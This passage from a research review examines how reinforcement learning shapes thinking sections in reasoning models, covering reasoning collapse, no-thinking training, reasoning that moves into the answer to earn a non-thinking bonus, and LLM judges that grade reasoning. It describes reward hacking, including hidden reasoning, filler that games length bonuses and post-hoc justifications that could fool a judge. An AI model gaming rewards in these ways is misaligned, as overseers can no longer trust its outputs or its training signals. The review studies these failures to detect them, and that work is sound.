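With five solutions, the variant without thinking scored about one point lower on average at each model size. Differences that small could be noise, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions. Some differences on individual benchmarks were larger, and they went in both directions. On MATH, the 1.5B model scored 71.6% with the thinking prompt and 63.2% without it, while the 0.5B model scored 58.6% with it and 62.4% without it.

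This comparison reveals little about the value of reasoning, because the models with the thinking prompt often weren't reasoning either. A more useful comparison is with a version that did write out its reasoning, after supervised training on examples from GPT-4.1 nano. Qi and colleagues tested the 3B models on complete solutions and again after cutting the last 10% from each one, which removed the final answers:

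| 3B model | Complete solutions | Last 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.1% | 34.5% |
| Supervised reasoning examples first | 54.8% | 47.1% |

Written reasoning gave no advantage when the model was given complete solutions, because these already contained the working and the model mostly had to pick one. On GSM8K it answered 93.3% of questions correctly, and for 87.7% it had copied a correct answer. When it had to finish the calculation, the model without readable reasoning did much worse. Leaving the thinking section empty therefore saved tokens on the training task but reduced accuracy on a slightly different one. The supervised examples may also have taught some mathematics, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

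### Guessing on subjective questions

Reasoning can also shrink when no reward depends on format. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models on four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, with human judgments as the correct answers. In two tasks, the model judges whether a user's query or a generated response breaks sensitivity guidelines. In the other two, it judges whether a response's text or the title it recommends suits the query. The reward depended only on the final label.

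After about 70 steps of GRPO, the average response length fell sharply, which Dong and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". Their explanation is that guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning first, and improved faster. The reasoning didn't disappear completely, at least in the checkpoints they evaluated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses on query sensitivity shrank from about 300 tokens to about 170.

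Equal rewards alone wouldn't favour short responses, since this reward didn't penalise length. But standard GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so it reinforces each token in a short correct response more strongly than each token in a long one. That may have contributed.

The next table shows macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the "yes" and "no" classes equal weight however common each is. "Direct" and "reasoning" are scores before reinforcement learning.

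| Task | Mistral-7B, direct | Mistral-7B, reasoning | Mistral-7B, after GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.493 |
| Text quality | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.490 | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.558 |
| Title quality | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.519 |

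Before training, requiring reasoning helped Mistral on every task. It helped Qwen on query sensitivity and text quality, hurt it on response sensitivity, and made little difference on title quality. With reasoning, a leading proprietary model did slightly worse on query sensitivity and text quality, and about the same on the other tasks.

Qwen's result on query sensitivity looks most like a real loss. Before GRPO, reasoning had raised its macro-F1 by almost 0.06, but after GRPO the score fell back to its level without reasoning. Training may have reinforced this change because the reward counted each correct label equally, while macro-F1 gives the rarer class extra weight. A model that favored the more common label could earn more reward and still get a lower macro-F1.

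Dong and colleagues then tried to keep Qwen's reasoning long by adding a length term to the reward:

| Length term | Typical length on query sensitivity | Query sensitivity | Title quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 tokens | 0.749 | 0.519 |
| Bonus for every extra token | 8,192 tokens | 0.210 | 0.185 |
| Penalty for falling short of a target | 990 tokens | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Bonus only for correct answers below the target | 980 tokens | 0.851 | 0.572 |

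With the unlimited bonus, the model repeated nonsense until it reached the token limit. With the penalty, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. The conditional bonus worked best. For a response of $L$ tokens, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.0002L & \text{if the answer is correct and } L < 1000 \\ 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } L \ge 1000 \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

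A correct answer after 900 tokens therefore earned 1.18. Filler followed by a correct answer would earn the same bonus, so the rule doesn't guarantee useful reasoning. But the penalty produced responses of almost the same length with much lower scores, so length alone can't explain the improvement. On title quality, reasoning hadn't helped Qwen before training, yet the model trained to reason at length beat both of Qwen's original scores, so it can be a mistake to give up on reasoning too early.

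### Training a model not to think

Another way to measure the value of a thinking section is to train without one from the start. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Think or Not To Think* (earlier titled *Think or Not Think*), using Qwen2-VL-Instruct models that answer questions about images. In the thinking condition, the model earned a reward of 1 for correct tags and 1 for a correct answer. In the no-thinking condition, they prompted the model to answer directly and removed the format reward. The whole response then had to match the correct answer exactly, so any written reasoning would have made it wrong.

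| Benchmark | 2B, thinking | 2B, no thinking | 7B, thinking | 7B, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (counting and spatial relations) | 70.4% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| PuzzleVQA (visual patterns) | 52.5% | 70.9% | 66.6% | 80.7% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA (algorithmic puzzles) | 27.7% | 29.2% | 24.8% | 29.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 64.6% | 59.1% |
| MathVision (harder mathematics with images) | 16.5% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 18.1% |

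Training without thinking matched or beat training with thinking on perception and puzzle tasks. It also took far less time, such as 94 minutes instead of 1,587 on ImageNet, an image classification dataset.

In mathematics, however, thinking helped the 7B model on both benchmarks, and by almost 12 points on MathVista's word problems. The 2B model did better without thinking on MathVista as a whole, but worse on MathVision. Li and colleagues found that most of the 2B model's reasoning was trivial and contributed little to its answers. Whether a task needs written reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

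These results don't isolate the effect of the format reward, because the prompt and the answer check also changed. In a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of the thinking section, Li and colleagues took models trained to think and gave them an empty thinking section at test time. Scores on CVBench and the puzzles rose, but stayed well below those of models trained without thinking. On these tasks, writing out the reasoning lowered scores somewhat, even in models trained to do it.

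In some responses, the model reached one answer in the thinking section and put another in the answer tags. The answers in the tags were right more often. At least in those responses, the model wasn't simply copying the conclusion of its reasoning.

Li and colleagues also tried a format reward that gave the full bonus either for thinking and then answering or for answering directly, so the model had no reason to write a placeholder. Each model eventually settled on one approach for every question in a task, including the harder ones. On mathematics, the 7B model kept thinking, while the 2B model stopped. Answering directly worked well for the 2B model on MathVista, where it scored 50.2%, but on MathVision it scored only 13.2%, compared with 16.5% when trained to think.

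Other work on classification and vision is consistent with this. *GenCLS++* (2025), a study of text classification, got its best result by applying reinforcement learning to a model that answered without reasoning first. In *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) added a reward for thinking more and found that it could help on complicated visual tasks and hurt on simple ones. The method in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) includes training with no thinking and no format reward.

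Average accuracy can hide how much the need for reasoning varies between questions. In *Think or Not?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model answered 52.1% of questions correctly with or without reasoning, and another 14.5% correctly only without it. This suggests letting the model choose whether to reason on each question, but it kept reasoning in full even when the prompt allowed it to skip reasoning on easy ones. The researchers concluded that a model has to learn this choice through supervised training.

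### Reasoning that moves into the answer

An empty thinking section doesn't always mean that the model has stopped reasoning. Hybrid models that earn a bonus for not thinking may reason in the answer instead, and *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* measures how far this goes under a reward with these values:

| Mode, judged by the marker | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | 2 | −1 |

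Suppose reasoning gives the model a probability $q$ of being correct. If it reasons in the thinking section, it earns $q$ on average. If it closes that section first and then reasons in the answer, it earns

$$2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$$

This is larger whenever $q$ is above one half. At $q = 0.8$, hiding the reasoning earns 1.4 on average instead of 0.8.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and looked for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in responses that counted as non-thinking. The table shows how often those words appeared on three mathematics benchmarks, under this reward and under their improved version:

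| Training step | Original reward | Improved reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

Such words are only a rough sign of reasoning, but response lengths support the finding. An early version of AutoThink, a hybrid model, averaged 10,845 tokens for "non-thinking" responses on AIME 2024, almost as many as the 11,976 it used when thinking.

The improved reward limits the length of non-thinking responses to each question. The limit is twice the average length of the final solution, after the closing think tag, in the model's thinking responses to that question. A non-thinking response that exceeds the limit earns −2, even if it is correct. Hard questions usually have longer solutions, so their limits are higher. After this training, non-thinking responses on AIME 2024 averaged 995 tokens.

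Reasoning can move into the answer even without a bonus for the marker. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, where the chat template supplies an empty thinking section. On 90 AIME problems, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the average number of reflective words and phrases rose from 1.3 to 13.0.

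Zhu and colleagues argue that training mostly reactivated the reasoning the model already used in thinking mode. To test this, they exaggerated the change that training had made to the model's weights. The model then wrote a closing think tag in up to 51% of responses, although the template had already closed the thinking section. The tag usually came about 91% of the way through the response, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode. Accuracy reached 72%, compared with 74% for the original model with thinking.

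On these AIME problems, an empty thinking section clearly lowered accuracy at first, since the original model scored 17% in non-thinking mode and 74% in thinking mode. The accuracy reward then brought much of the reasoning back, but outside the thinking section. On the Netflix tasks, the same kind of reward had shortened the reasoning, probably because a quick guess often did as well there, whereas long reasoning earns many more correct answers on AIME.

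### Paying a judge to read the reasoning

If a pattern of tags can't identify real reasoning, a language model can read the thinking section and grade it. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, used Gemini-2.5-Pro to ask three yes-or-no questions about each thinking section. Is the logic sound? Do its claims agree with the image, the question and known facts? Does the answer follow from it? The thinking score is the average of the three verdicts. The model also states whether a question needs reasoning, and the judge checks that decision. The total reward is

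$$R = 0.9 \times (R_{\text{decision}} \times R_{\text{thinking}} \times R_{\text{answer}}) + 0.1 \times R_{\text{format}}$$

If a question needs reasoning and the model writes only a placeholder in the thinking section, the thinking score should be 0. The response then earns only 0.1, for format, even if the answer is correct, while a correct answer with sound reasoning earns 1.

Adding the thinking reward raised scores on four reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.2 points over training with the answer reward alone. Multiplying the three reward scores seems to be important. When Shu and colleagues averaged them instead, accuracy on MathVision was 46.1%, compared with 49.4% for the product and 47.3% for the answer reward alone. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, because with averaging a correct answer could make up for poor reasoning.

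*SAIL-RL* also reports a large difference between thinking and not thinking:

| Strategy | MathVision | OCRBench (reading text in images) |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | 27.6% | 90.5% |
| Always think | 48.7% | 88.7% |
| Decide for each question, with a reward for deciding well | 49.4% | 91.3% |

The model that chose when to think used thinking on 99.8% of MathVision questions and 7.5% of OCRBench questions. The "never think" scores are identical to those of the original model before any reasoning training, so the 21-point gap on MathVision probably includes the benefit of that training as well as the accuracy lost by leaving the thinking section empty.

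The judge is expensive to run. Training used 70,000 questions, with five responses to each and three passes through the data, for a total of about 1.05 million responses. Applying each of the four grading prompts separately would take about 4.2 million judgments. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a smaller open model, could replace Gemini with a loss of only 1.0 to 1.2 points on three benchmarks.

A judge also gives the model new ways to game the reward. The consistency prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the reasoning is true. One of its examples of consistent reasoning is that the sun is cold and cold things are blue, so the sun is blue. The fact check should catch that, but a justification written after the model has settled on an answer would be harder to catch because it could be logical, factual and consistent. None of the judge's questions tests whether the model needed the reasoning to find the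 answer. The judge also checks the logic without seeing a reference answer, so it may accept a plausible mistake. Multiplying the judge's score by the answer score limits the damage, since a persuasive but wrong response still earns only the format reward.

The check on the model's decision has a different weakness because its prompt classifies questions by type, treating recognition and counting as simple and calculation as complex. A rule based only on the question could require reasoning that doesn't help a particular model. Li and colleagues' 2B model, for example, did better on MathVista without thinking.

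### Telling cheating from economy

The most direct test is to track accuracy on hard questions as the thinking sections become empty. If accuracy holds steady, the model is skipping reasoning it didn't need. If it falls while accuracy on easy questions stays the same, the model is missing questions it could have answered correctly by reasoning.

An overall average can hide a loss of accuracy on hard questions. Suppose a test has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. If accuracy stays at 95% on the easy questions but falls from 40% to 20% on the hard ones, the average drops only from 89.5% to 87.5%. The hard questions should be ones that an earlier checkpoint could sometimes solve by reasoning, because accuracy can't fall on questions it never solved.

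A fall in accuracy could still have another cause, such as general damage from training. Researchers can check by making the final model reason, for example by writing the first step of its thinking section for it. If accuracy recovers, the model could still reason usefully but had stopped doing so. If it doesn't, reasoning may be useless for the task, or the model may have lost the ability to do it. A parallel training run that keeps the reasoning, like the one with Dong and colleagues' conditional bonus, can help distinguish between these last two explanations.

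In all of these tests, researchers also need to measure the length of the answer section and read a sample of answers. Otherwise, a model that had moved its reasoning into the answer section, as Qwen3 did, would appear to have learned to answer without reasoning.
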